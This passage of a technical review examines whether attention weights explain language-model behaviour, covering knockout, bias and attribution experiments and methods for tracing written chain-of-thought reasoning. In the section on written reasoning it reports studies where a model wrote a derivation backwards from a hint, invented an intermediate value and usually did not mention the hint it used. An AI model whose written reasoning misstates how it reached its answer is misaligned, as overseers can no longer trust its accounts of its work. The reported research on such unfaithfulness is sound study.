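| Bias | Chosen weights grow and the others shrink | Queries, keys and values |
| Average query | The whole attention pattern | Keys and values |
| Output replacement | Everything the head adds to the residual stream | The other heads in the layer |

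In every case, later layers receive altered vectors, so their queries, keys and values can change too. Some heads may compensate for the change, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 do.

### Unnatural internal states

All of these methods can put a model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. A researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the far right with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top. The combined state lies about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle, although both coordinates came from natural states.

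Grant and colleagues found that three common ways of altering a model's internal vectors shifted them away from their natural states. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. But it is misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs, because the model may then give the answer the researchers expected for a different reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could notice when an intervention works through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

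One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, measuring how far the altered state lies from the nearest natural one was worse than guessing at spotting misleading successes in all four models. A researcher therefore can't validate an intervention just by showing that the altered state looks natural.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one type of intervention on a grammar task, although that intervention deliberately excluded the main directions in which natural states vary. The test can also miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. Liu and Chen replaced internal vectors rather than blocking attention, so these rates may not apply to attention knockout.

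### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya used a bias to test whether extra attention helps a model. They first noted that average attention falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 50 positions back received about 90 per cent less attention than one 5 positions back.

They suspected that function words help carry information across this distance by passing it from one to the next. They counted articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks as function words. If they were right, and if attention limited this process, more attention to these words should help the model use earlier text.

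Dangal and Shakya added the same bias (0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2) to every function word in every head and layer. They report that a bias of 2 raised attention to function words five positions back by 16 to 24 per cent, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The table shows the effects on the four models in percentage points.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
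|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (0.33 points at best) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse with every bias, by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances and 1.53 worse at longer ones, with a net effect of about zero |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning it accompanies the processing of context but doesn't control it. In their view, function words help through the information that builds up in the words' internal vectors, regardless of how much attention they receive.

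The evidence for harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B is weak. It comes from only two seeds, and Dangal and Shakya call it preliminary. The largest harm came from the smallest bias, 0.1, which can raise any weight by at most 11 per cent. If extra attention caused the harm, we would expect a bias of 2 to do more damage than a bias of 0.1, so the result may be noise.

The null results are also hard to interpret, partly because Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They acknowledge that an attention sink might have absorbed the bias at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where some of the null results matter most.

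Even the measured increase is surprisingly small. By the formula for a bias, adding 2 raises a head's attention to function words by as little as 16 to 24 per cent only if those words already have about 80 per cent of its attention. OPT's starting figure of 0.0113 is also the paper's average for tokens of all kinds at that distance, so the check may have included words other than function words. If so, attention to function words rose by more than the paper reports, and the null results would be stronger evidence.

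A more basic problem is that the figures in the table may not measure the models' predictions. The paper reports the effects of the bias as changes in "degradation", but its only formula for degradation describes how attention falls with distance.

The design also limits what a null result can show. A uniform bias strengthens every head's attention to the chosen words, including heads that suppress what they attend to, so opposite effects could cancel. Function words also seldom contain the answer, so more attention to "the" might not affect a stance classifier even if more attention to "tram line" would help it. Experiments that boost attention to a target's words are therefore a closer test.

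Dangal and Shakya also compared models on a retrieval task. Each prompt had four facts about people with invented names, separated by unrelated text, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. The paper's figures show that attention at that distance had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT and by 90 per cent in LLaMA, so the model that kept more of its attention did better. This contradicts Dangal and Shakya's claim that the results are the opposite of what the models' attention predicts.

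Another pattern in the same results supports the paper's conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36 per cent at a distance of 10 tokens to 84 per cent at 80, even though average attention falls over that range. But longer distances also put more text between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Dangal and Shakya's evidence that function words do help comes partly from inserting commas. In GPT-2, commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, while the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.029, though they inserted the content words at random positions, so placement may explain part of the difference. They argue that a comma creates a new position where the model can gather information, whereas a bias only redirects attention to existing positions. But a bias in every layer also changes the vectors that later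 layers receive, so it does more than redirect attention to fixed information.

### Blocking a heavily attended token

A more direct test is to block attention to a token that receives a lot of it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues did this in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) with one artificial token. They kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted the token's input vector until the model could reproduce a whole passage from it. In some layers, the token received 20 to 60 per cent of all attention.

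The vector also made the models worse at other tasks, even when the original passage was still in the prompt. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the best of four continuations, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from about 62 to 41 per cent. The attention figures suggest that this happened because the vector drew attention away from the real text.

To test this, Tarasov and colleagues blocked all attention to the vector in chosen layers. They blocked one layer at a time, then worked upwards from the first layer, and then downwards from the last:

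| Layers blocked | HellaSwag accuracy | Reproducing the passage |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Unchanged or slightly better | Much worse |
| One of the late layers with the most attention | Little change | Little change |
| First layer upwards | Back to normal after the first several layers | Progressively worse |
| Last layer downwards | Still poor until the block reached the early layers | (not compared here) |

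The damage therefore came from the early layers, although the late layers put the most attention on the vector. Tarasov and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, and describe the concentration of attention as a symptom of the damage.

There are two likely reasons why the late attention mattered so little. The vector was the first token, where attention sinks usually form, so many late heads may have been idle. The model could also have copied information from the vector to other positions in earlier layers. Either would make a heatmap of the late layers misleading. However, the experiment compared the same token in different layers, so it didn't test whether the tokens with the most attention within an early layer have the most influence.

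In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied a more natural case, in which a model sees an answer from an outside source. For example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. They blocked attention to the reported number in layers 20 to 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

Blocking attention to the number reported by the calculator lowered the log-probability of the wrong answer by 1.43, which cut its probability to about a quarter. The log-probability was then close to its level when the prompt contained no calculator result. Blocking attention to randomly chosen tokens in the question changed it by only 0.005. This is good evidence that attention to the reported number affected the answer, because the random blocks also forced heads to redistribute their weights and had almost no effect. In seven models, blocking attention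 to the number in a similar range of layers removed 39 to 71 per cent of its influence.

Kawada and Kellis found that different layers mattered depending on which positions they blocked. When they stopped every later position from reading the number, the early layers mattered more than layers 20 to 28, because early attention can spread the number to many positions. When they stopped only the position that produces the answer from reading it, the later layers mattered more. Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to their vector from every position, so the same effect may explain some of the importance they found in the early layers.

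A knockout can also miss an important source. In another task, the models had to solve systems of equations, and the proposed answer was 13 tokens long. Blocking attention to the answer removed only 2.5 per cent of its influence in Llama and 24 per cent in Qwen, because later positions held copies of it. Blocking the last position's attention to "late" in the tram prompt could miss that word's influence in the same way if an early head had already copied its information into the question.

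Kawada and Kellis compared the reported number with the result for random tokens, not with the result for other heavily attended tokens. Their experiment therefore shows that a particular set of attention links mattered, but it doesn't show that the size of an attention weight predicts how much a link matters.

### Choosing heads by what they write

Researchers can also test whether attention identifies important heads by choosing heads in different ways, disrupting them, and comparing the damage. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) did this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* for heads that find an answer in a long text. They used NoLiMa, a test in which the question may share no words with the relevant passage, so a model can't find the answer by matching words.

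Their method, LOCOS, measures how much a head's output raises the score of the right answer. For each token that a head reads, it calculates:

contribution = α × (u · Wv)

Here α is the attention weight, v is the value vector and W is the head's output matrix, so Wv is what the head would copy at an attention weight of 1. The vector u represents the answer token, and its dot product with the model's final vector gives that token's score. In the paper's illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" and the right answer is the name "Yuki". The head with an attention weight of 0.30 contributes almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while the head with a weight of 0.08 raises it by 1.3.

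LOCOS adds up a head's contributions from the relevant passage and subtracts the average it contributes from an equally long stretch of other text. A head that raises the answer's score whichever text it attends to therefore doesn't rank highly.

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the top heads with average ones. They scored the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 0.401 to 0.000 when they altered the 50 heads that LOCOS ranked highest. It fell only to 0.292 when they altered 50 heads chosen by the best existing method based on attention. Altering random heads made little difference.

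The existing method was at a disadvantage, though, because it looks for heads whose most attended token is also the token the model writes. That suits copying, which NoLiMa is designed to avoid. Gema and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison that kept the LOCOS calculation but replaced the full contribution with the attention weight α alone. The table shows the overlap scores for three of the six models. A lower score means the method found more important heads.

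| Model and number of heads altered | Chosen by attention weight | Chosen by LOCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 50 heads | 0.148 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B, 50 heads | 0.346 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 20 heads | 0.118 | 0.369 |

LOCOS also did better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were about equal on the other two models. Attention weights were a useful guide to important heads when the researchers knew which passage was relevant and compared it with the rest of the text. Also considering what the heads write made the choice of heads more reliable, but not better in every model. LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it can miss heads that work through later layers.

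Gema and colleagues also disrupted heads that contributed strongly to the answer's score, but mainly from text outside the relevant passage. The models' answers stayed about as good as before, which suggests that LOCOS does not succeed merely because it picks heads that raise the answer's score. Disrupting the top LOCOS heads left simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training nearly intact, so these heads seem to matter specifically for finding information in the prompt.

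The results were more mixed on other tasks with long texts. On MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs, disrupting the LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But for both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B, disrupting the heads chosen by the older attention method had a larger effect.

These experiments are also strong evidence that attention patterns can affect the output. Replacing a head's query with an average one changes where the head reads but leaves its value and output matrices alone, and doing this to 50 heads destroyed Qwen3-8B's performance on NoLiMa. Dangal and Shakya's null results therefore can't mean that attention in general has no effect on what a model does with its context.

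### Predicting the effect of an intervention

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) predicted the effects of some knockouts without using raw attention weights. The residual stream is a running total and an attention score is a dot product, so researchers can split each score into one part from each earlier component, such as a head or a feed-forward layer.

Chen and colleagues measured how much each component's contribution to a head's attention scores varied across the positions the head could read. They used the variation because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights. A component with a high interaction score therefore strongly affects where later heads attend. They calculated similar scores for the feed-forward layers from the length of the vector each component adds to a layer's input.

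They then removed a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later feed-forward layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the interaction scores and this decline was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention layers and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers.

These correlations are high, but the test design made high correlations easier to get. Chen and colleagues tested about five components from each layer and chose them to cover the full range of scores, and five very different components are easier to rank than five similar ones. The correlations also concern how components affect one another, so they don't show that the darkest words on a heatmap matter most. The higher set, for the feed-forward layers, doesn't involve attention weights.

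Chen and colleagues also used the split to trace an answer back to the words in the prompt, and compared the results with those from raw attention weights. When they divided credit among tokens by attention weight alone, the first token ranked highest in 32 per cent of prompts from the task about Mary and John. The first token never ranked highest when they also accounted for what each token contributed to the layer's output, so they needed no special rule to remove the attention sink.

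Even this improved measure doesn't measure causal importance. First-layer heads scored highly on every prompt, including prompts that didn't require the model to identify a repeated name. Chen and colleagues could recognise this only by comparing the two kinds of prompt, and they recommend using their scores alongside interventions.

### Optimising a bias

The bias had little effect on function words, but it had a clear effect when Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, applied it to words that contained an answer. They hid three contradictory messages in a long text, giving a password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". When asked for the password, the model usually gave the first one. As they increased the bias on the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to 40 per cent, and the model's answer switched from "Yin" to "Vin".

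Zhang and colleagues turned this into an attribution method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). It gives each input token i its own bias, αᵢ, which is the same in every head and layer, and adjusts the biases to minimise:

−log p(answer | prompt, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

The first term gets smaller as the answer becomes more likely. The second term penalizes each bias, where σ turns the bias into a number between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token keeps a high bias only if extra attention to it makes the answer more likely by enough to outweigh the penalty.

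The final biases are the tokens' importance scores. Zhang and colleagues left the model's original attention weights out of these scores because those weights also reflect a token's position and the structure of the text. ABO therefore scores tokens by how changes in attention affect the output.

One experiment compared ABO with six other attribution methods on texts that contained one password among irrelevant material. The table shows the percentage of the total score that some of the methods gave to the relevant parts of the prompt (the instructions, the password message and the question) for Mistral 7B.

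| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| AT2, the best of the six | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, the other six methods each gave more than 90 per cent of their score to irrelevant text. They often highlighted common words such as "the" and "of", or the breaks between sentences. This weakens Bastings and Filippova's advice to use input attribution instead of attention, at least for long prompts. Gradient methods, which they recommended, did little better than giving every token the same score.

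ABO also gave about 85 per cent of its score to irrelevant text at that length. But this measure penalises every method, because tiny scores on thousands of irrelevant words add up. Per token, ABO scored the relevant parts about 25 times as highly as the rest, and AT2 about 8 times. A heatmap from either method could still make the right part of the prompt stand out.

The test also assumes that the surrounding text has no effect on the answer, which the researchers didn't measure. In another test, which avoids this assumption, they deleted 95 per cent of the tokens in long documents, starting with the lowest-scoring, and asked Qwen3-14B questions about what was left. It answered 51.2 per cent correctly with ABO's scores and 36.2 per cent with the best of the other methods.

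Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ABO's scores can vary from run to run and that optimising biases separately for each example takes a lot of computation. The words that would change an output if attention to them changed are also not always the words that produced it. In one maths problem, 20 per cent of the students in a dance class take contemporary dance and 25 per cent "of the remaining" students take jazz. A model calculated 25 per cent of the whole class, as if "remaining" were not there. A bias on that word corrected the answer, and biases on words the researchers chose by hand corrected 45 of 50 similar mistakes.

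The word "remaining" needed a bias because the model had used it too little. ABO could therefore give a high score to a word that barely affected the original answer, if more attention to that word would have made the answer more likely. In the tram sentence, a high score for "late" would show that more attention to "late" makes "against" more likely, but the model might have chosen "against" mainly because of "again".

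## Can attention show the steps of a model's written reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. The model takes in everything it has written so far, so each sentence becomes input to the later ones. Asked for the writer's stance towards the tram line, a model might write:

1. The target is the new tram line.
2. The writer complains that it is late again.
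3. The praise is for the bus drivers, not for the tram.
4. So the stance is against.

Averaging the attention weights between each pair of sentences in a model's written reasoning gives a small table that seems to show how the argument fits together. But if sentence 4 puts most of its weight on sentence 2, that does not necessarily mean sentence 2 led to sentence 4.

### Why the map could mislead

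In written reasoning, the attention a sentence receives can differ from its effect on the output for the same reasons as in a prompt. A sentence can receive attention because it is recent, or because its position holds information from somewhere else. Written reasoning adds a problem, because the written steps may not be the steps that produced the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented a value of 0.8 to get that result. An attention map of the derivation might show each line attending to the one before, just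 as it would if the model had worked forwards from the problem.

Models usually don't mention such hints when they use them. In one set of tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. They also cite a warning that these tests can overstate the problem, and they accept that a chain of thought can leave out a lot and still be informative.

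By one definition, a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it includes every important cause of that answer. Researchers can test whether a step matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Missing causes are harder to find because, if the model memorised the answer or used a shortcut it didn't write down, the chain has no sentence about that cause for the model to attend to.

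### Finding receiver heads

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested whether attention picks out important sentences. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, and ten maths problems that it solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem, giving 20 texts that averaged 144 sentences.

For every attention head, the researchers averaged the weights between all the tokens in each pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received, on average, from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. To find those heads, the researchers used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. They called the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads."

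Heads that scored highly on half of the problems tended to score highly on the other half (a correlation of 0.67), so receiver heads are a fairly stable feature of the model. They also tended to favour the same sentences as one another, with an average correlation of 0.60 among the top 16, compared with 0.45 among randomly selected heads. Much of the agreement therefore isn't specific to receiver heads.

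A sentence's position may account for some of its attention score. An early sentence scores higher because the model has few other sentences to attend to at first, and a late sentence scores higher because it is closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects overturned their results, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences.

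### Resampling and suppressing sentences

To measure a sentence's importance without using attention, Bogdan and colleagues made the model write the rest of its reasoning again, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second set the model usually wrote a different sentence at that point, and sometimes one with nearly the same meaning. They discarded the near-repeats and calculated:

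importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

KL divergence measures how much the two distributions of final answers differ. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt ("Wait...") had more influence than sentences that contained calculations.

An older method gave a different result. When the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. Both results can be right, because a calculation changes what the model can answer at that moment, but a plan the model wrote earlier may have already made that calculation inevitable.

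For their third measure, attention knockout, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed for each token of the later sentences. The text stayed the same, so this estimates one sentence's direct effect on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

The table shows how well the three measures agreed about which sentences affected later ones, as rank correlations averaged over the 20 texts.

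| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Attention and resampling agreed better than chance in 18 of the 20 texts, so receiver heads carry some information about which sentences are important. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ranks, which is too little to identify the decisive sentence in a particular chain of thought with any confidence.

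The two experimental measures agreed with each other no better than attention agreed with either of them, so it would be unfair to blame the disagreement on attention alone. Neely and colleagues found much the same for attribution methods on DistilBERT. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the measures capture different kinds of influence and that resampling is noisy. This is a reasonable defence of the measures, but it also means that none of them can serve as the standard for the others.

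The researchers also removed receiver heads to see whether the model needed them. The intact model solved 64.1 per cent of 32 problems. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads, reduced accuracy to 27.7 per cent, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3 per cent. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. However, like other experiments that remove whole heads, this one doesn't show that the sentences receiver heads attend to most are the important ones.

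### One problem, three measures

Bogdan and colleagues followed in detail how a model worked out the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

After a dozen sentences, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead. This sentence was the most important in the text as measured by resampling, because the chance of a correct final answer rose sharply once the model had written it. Forcing the model to answer immediately didn't reveal the sentence's importance, since the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

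Receiver heads attended most to sentences that began a calculation or gave a key result, and the researchers used them to divide the text into stages. Suppression also revealed links between particular sentences. For example, blocking the sentence in which the model decided to check its answer of 20 bits strongly affected the much later sentence that gave 19 bits and the one that explained the difference.

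Together, the three measures support a plausible explanation of this example, which the researchers chose to illustrate the methods. The correlations across all 20 texts suggest that the measures often agree less closely.

Some later work relies on attention alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making a model's written reasoning less useful for training copies of the model, scores each sentence by the attention it receives through receiver heads. It treats the high-scoring sentences as thought anchors and describes the score as identifying influential sentences. The correlations in *Thought Anchors* are too weak to support that claim for individual sentences.

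### Guilty or innocent

In a five-day project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated several of these experiments on legal reasoning. They used an AI model to write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, and had reasoning models decide whether the defendant was guilty. Most of their analysis covers 18 cases in which a model's verdict varied from run to run.

Resampling again found sentences with a large effect on the verdict, but most of them recalled facts of the case instead of planning or expressing doubt. Attention didn't identify these sentences well. It went mainly to recent sentences, most of the influential sentences received less attention than average, and the correlation between attention and importance was 0.23. The sentence that gave the verdict didn't attend strongly to them either, apart from a few examples that the researchers describe as cherry-picked.

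This correlation is close to the 0.22 from the maths problems, but the two aren't directly comparable. JeaniceK and colleagues averaged attention without restricting it to receiver heads, and they measured effects on the verdict, not on later sentences. Their attention analysis also seems to rest on a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, for which they had only five cases and ten reruns. They say the result may reflect too little data.

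In one masking experiment, researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The largest effects were usually on the next sentence. In a drugs case, deleting sentence 3 affected the predictions for sentence 19, but both sentences began with "The prosecution says" and mentioned the same legal threshold. Attention heads that copy repeated phrases could explain this effect.

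Deleting facts from the indictment likewise had the most effect on sentences that restated those facts. A sentence can therefore make another sentence's wording more predictable without contributing to the verdict. Deleting a fact can also make the fact look less important to the verdict than it was, because its restatements remain in the text.

The researchers also tracked how the verdict developed by inserting "VERDICT:" after each sentence and recording whether "innocent" or "guilty" scored higher. The leading verdict sometimes switched late in the reasoning. They then trained probes to predict the leading verdict from the model's internal states. The table shows how often the best probe of each kind was right on new cases.

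| Probe | Correct |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 95% |
| Small neural network, averaged over tokens | 81% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 72% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 24% |

The researchers suspect that the worst probes always predicted the same verdict. If so, always predicting the other verdict would have been right about 76 per cent of the time, which makes the linear probe's 72 per cent unimpressive and the attention probe's 95 per cent a more modest success. Either way, the attention weights belong to the probe rather than the model, so they don't show which sentence of the reasoning led the model to its verdict.

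JeaniceK and colleagues found little overlap between the sentences that their different measures picked out. They contrast this with correlations in *Thought Anchors* that they treat as high, but those were about 0.2, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest. They also used different models for different measures, which could explain some of the disagreement between the measures.

### Attention as one ingredient

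Instead of using attention by itself, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, multiply each attention weight by a gradient:

influence = |A × ∂L/∂A|

A is the attention weight and L is the model's loss, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the token it wrote. The product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight fell to zero while the others stayed fixed. A large weight scores low if changing it would have little effect on the loss. Xu and colleagues average these scores over heads, scale them into shares, and average the shares within each pair of reasoning steps.

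In a comparison of correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, the early layers for incorrect answers focused on the step the model was writing and made little use of the question. In the late layers, the final summary of an incorrect answer depended mostly on itself and the last few steps, while the summary of a correct answer depended more on earlier reasoning. The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of each influence, so the maps can't show whether an earlier step supported the answer or worked against it.

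The researchers tested whether these patterns matter by changing them while the model was running. If the question's share of a head's attention falls below a minimum in an early layer, their method raises that share. For example, if the share is 0.05 and the minimum is 0.20, the method adds log(0.20/0.05), or about 1.39, to the score of every token in the question and lowers the scores of the current step to compensate. In late layers, it adds a small summary of the previous step to the start of the next one.

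Accuracy improved in all five models tested. This is better evidence than the maps alone, since it shows that strengthening these links can help. But the late-layer change adds information directly to the model's internal vectors, so an improvement from the combined method can't be attributed to attention alone. A reminder of the question might also help a model even when neglecting the question didn't cause its mistake.

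### Removing steps one at a time

AttriCoT, the main method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and measures how the log-probability of every later sentence changes. A linear model then uses these changes, rather than attention weights, to estimate how much each sentence contributed to each later one. Because the method keeps the rest of the text fixed, it needs only one run per sentence, while resampling needs hundreds.

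To compare methods, they removed the sentences each one ranked highest, up to 20 per cent of the earlier text, and measured how far the log-probability of a later sentence fell. The table shows the scores for school maths problems, with one column for each reasoning model. Higher scores are better.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
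| Suppression, from *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a larger model to rank the sentences | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Changing attention weights in one layer | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |

The attention-based method scored poorly, but the experiment did not test ordinary attention readings. Wei and colleagues built the method as a substitute for full runs that needs less compute. It sets the weights on a sentence to zero in one layer, then estimates the effect on the output, skipping the later layers. This shortcut could explain the low scores. The comparison also favours AttriCoT, because the test removes sentences and measures log-probability, just as AttriCoT does to calculate its scores.

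AttriCoT's scores suggest that a model's reliance on the prompt changes as it reasons. The first sentences of the reasoning depended heavily on the prompt, the next ones depended on it less, and those after the middle often depended on it more again. Wei and colleagues think the model may be checking its answer against the question then, but they haven't yet tested this.

### Following influence back to the prompt

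Part of the prompt may affect an early reasoning sentence, which affects a later one, which affects the answer. A link between two reasoning sentences therefore doesn't show how the prompt led to the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents a method, CAGE, that adds up the influence along all the paths from the prompt to the answer.

CAGE starts with any attribution method that scores how much each sentence affected each later one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. Suppose a model reads the tram text and a question, writes one sentence of reasoning, and then answers (the figures are invented):

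| Influence on | Tram text | Question | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Counting only direct influence, the question looks three times as important to the answer as the text. But the reasoning supplied 0.6 of the influence on the answer, and 0.8 of the influence on the reasoning came from the text. The text's total influence is therefore 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.58, and the question's is 0.42. For longer reasoning, one formula adds up every path, where A is the table of direct influences and I is the identity matrix:

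total influence = A(I − A)⁻¹

CAGE resembles attention rollout, but it follows influence from one generated sentence to the next rather than from layer to layer. Like rollout, it can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely. The paper presents the graph as an abstraction and doesn't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

CAGE can use attention weights but doesn't require them. One of the paper's five attribution methods multiplies them by integrated gradients. The table compares this method with two of the others on maths problems, after CAGE has added up the paths. The scores come from the sentence-deletion test described earlier, and lower is better.

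| Starting method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.297 | 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.239 | 0.409 | 0.302 | 0.218 |
| Replacing sentences | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.184 | 0.154 |

Including attention made the result slightly worse in three models and barely better in the fourth. Replacing sentences did best, but that method had an advantage because the test also replaces sentences. Neither result is evidence that attention adds information about what influenced the answer.

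### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

None of the methods so far explains how one sentence influences another inside the model. Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to do this. Each graph connects features and explains how a model chose a single token.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the graph in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing the model's feed-forward layers with a trained substitute made of features. They also hold the attention weights fixed at the values recorded in an ordinary run. Normally, a change in one feature can alter the weights, and because of the softmax, its effect then depends on everything else the head could read. With the weights fixed, each feature's input is the sum of the effects shown by the arrows leading to it.

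The graph includes attention but can't explain it. The researchers write that it accounts for what moved between positions but "not why the model moved that information". The "Aunt Sally" case described earlier is one example of this limitation. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It chose B, and the graph traced this to features on the letter "B" in the prompt but left out how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

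How much this matters depends on the prompt. The graphs worked well when the interesting part of the computation happened in the feed-forward layers, and Ameisen and colleagues tested many of their findings by suppressing features. But they found many prompts for which fixed attention made the graphs "essentially useless". A word with a low score in such a graph may still have been important, because it may have changed where a head attended.

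### Tracing an attention score to pairs of features

To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀWgⱼ)

Here fᵢ is a feature at the position that is reading, gⱼ is a feature at the position it reads from, and aᵢ and bⱼ are how active they are. W combines the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also has terms for constants and for what the features don't capture. A large positive term means its pair of features raised the score.

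For the question about the war, the important heads matched "correct answer" features on 1945 with features at the end of the prompt that indicated a multiple-choice answer was due. The heads also tended to attend to correct answers in general. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to another option, and they report that this confirmed the mechanism.

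They also measure the effect of each head's attention, by multiplying the attention weight by how strongly the head turns one feature into another. This connects why a head attends to a token with what happens as a result. Their best example is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they didn't, as with "red". The first group passed on information that the statement was plausible, and the second that something was wrong.

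When the researchers swapped the "yellow" feature for "red" in these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Because they altered only the queries, the swap directly changed only where the heads attended. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap with "banana" in dark red, which would look similar for either group.

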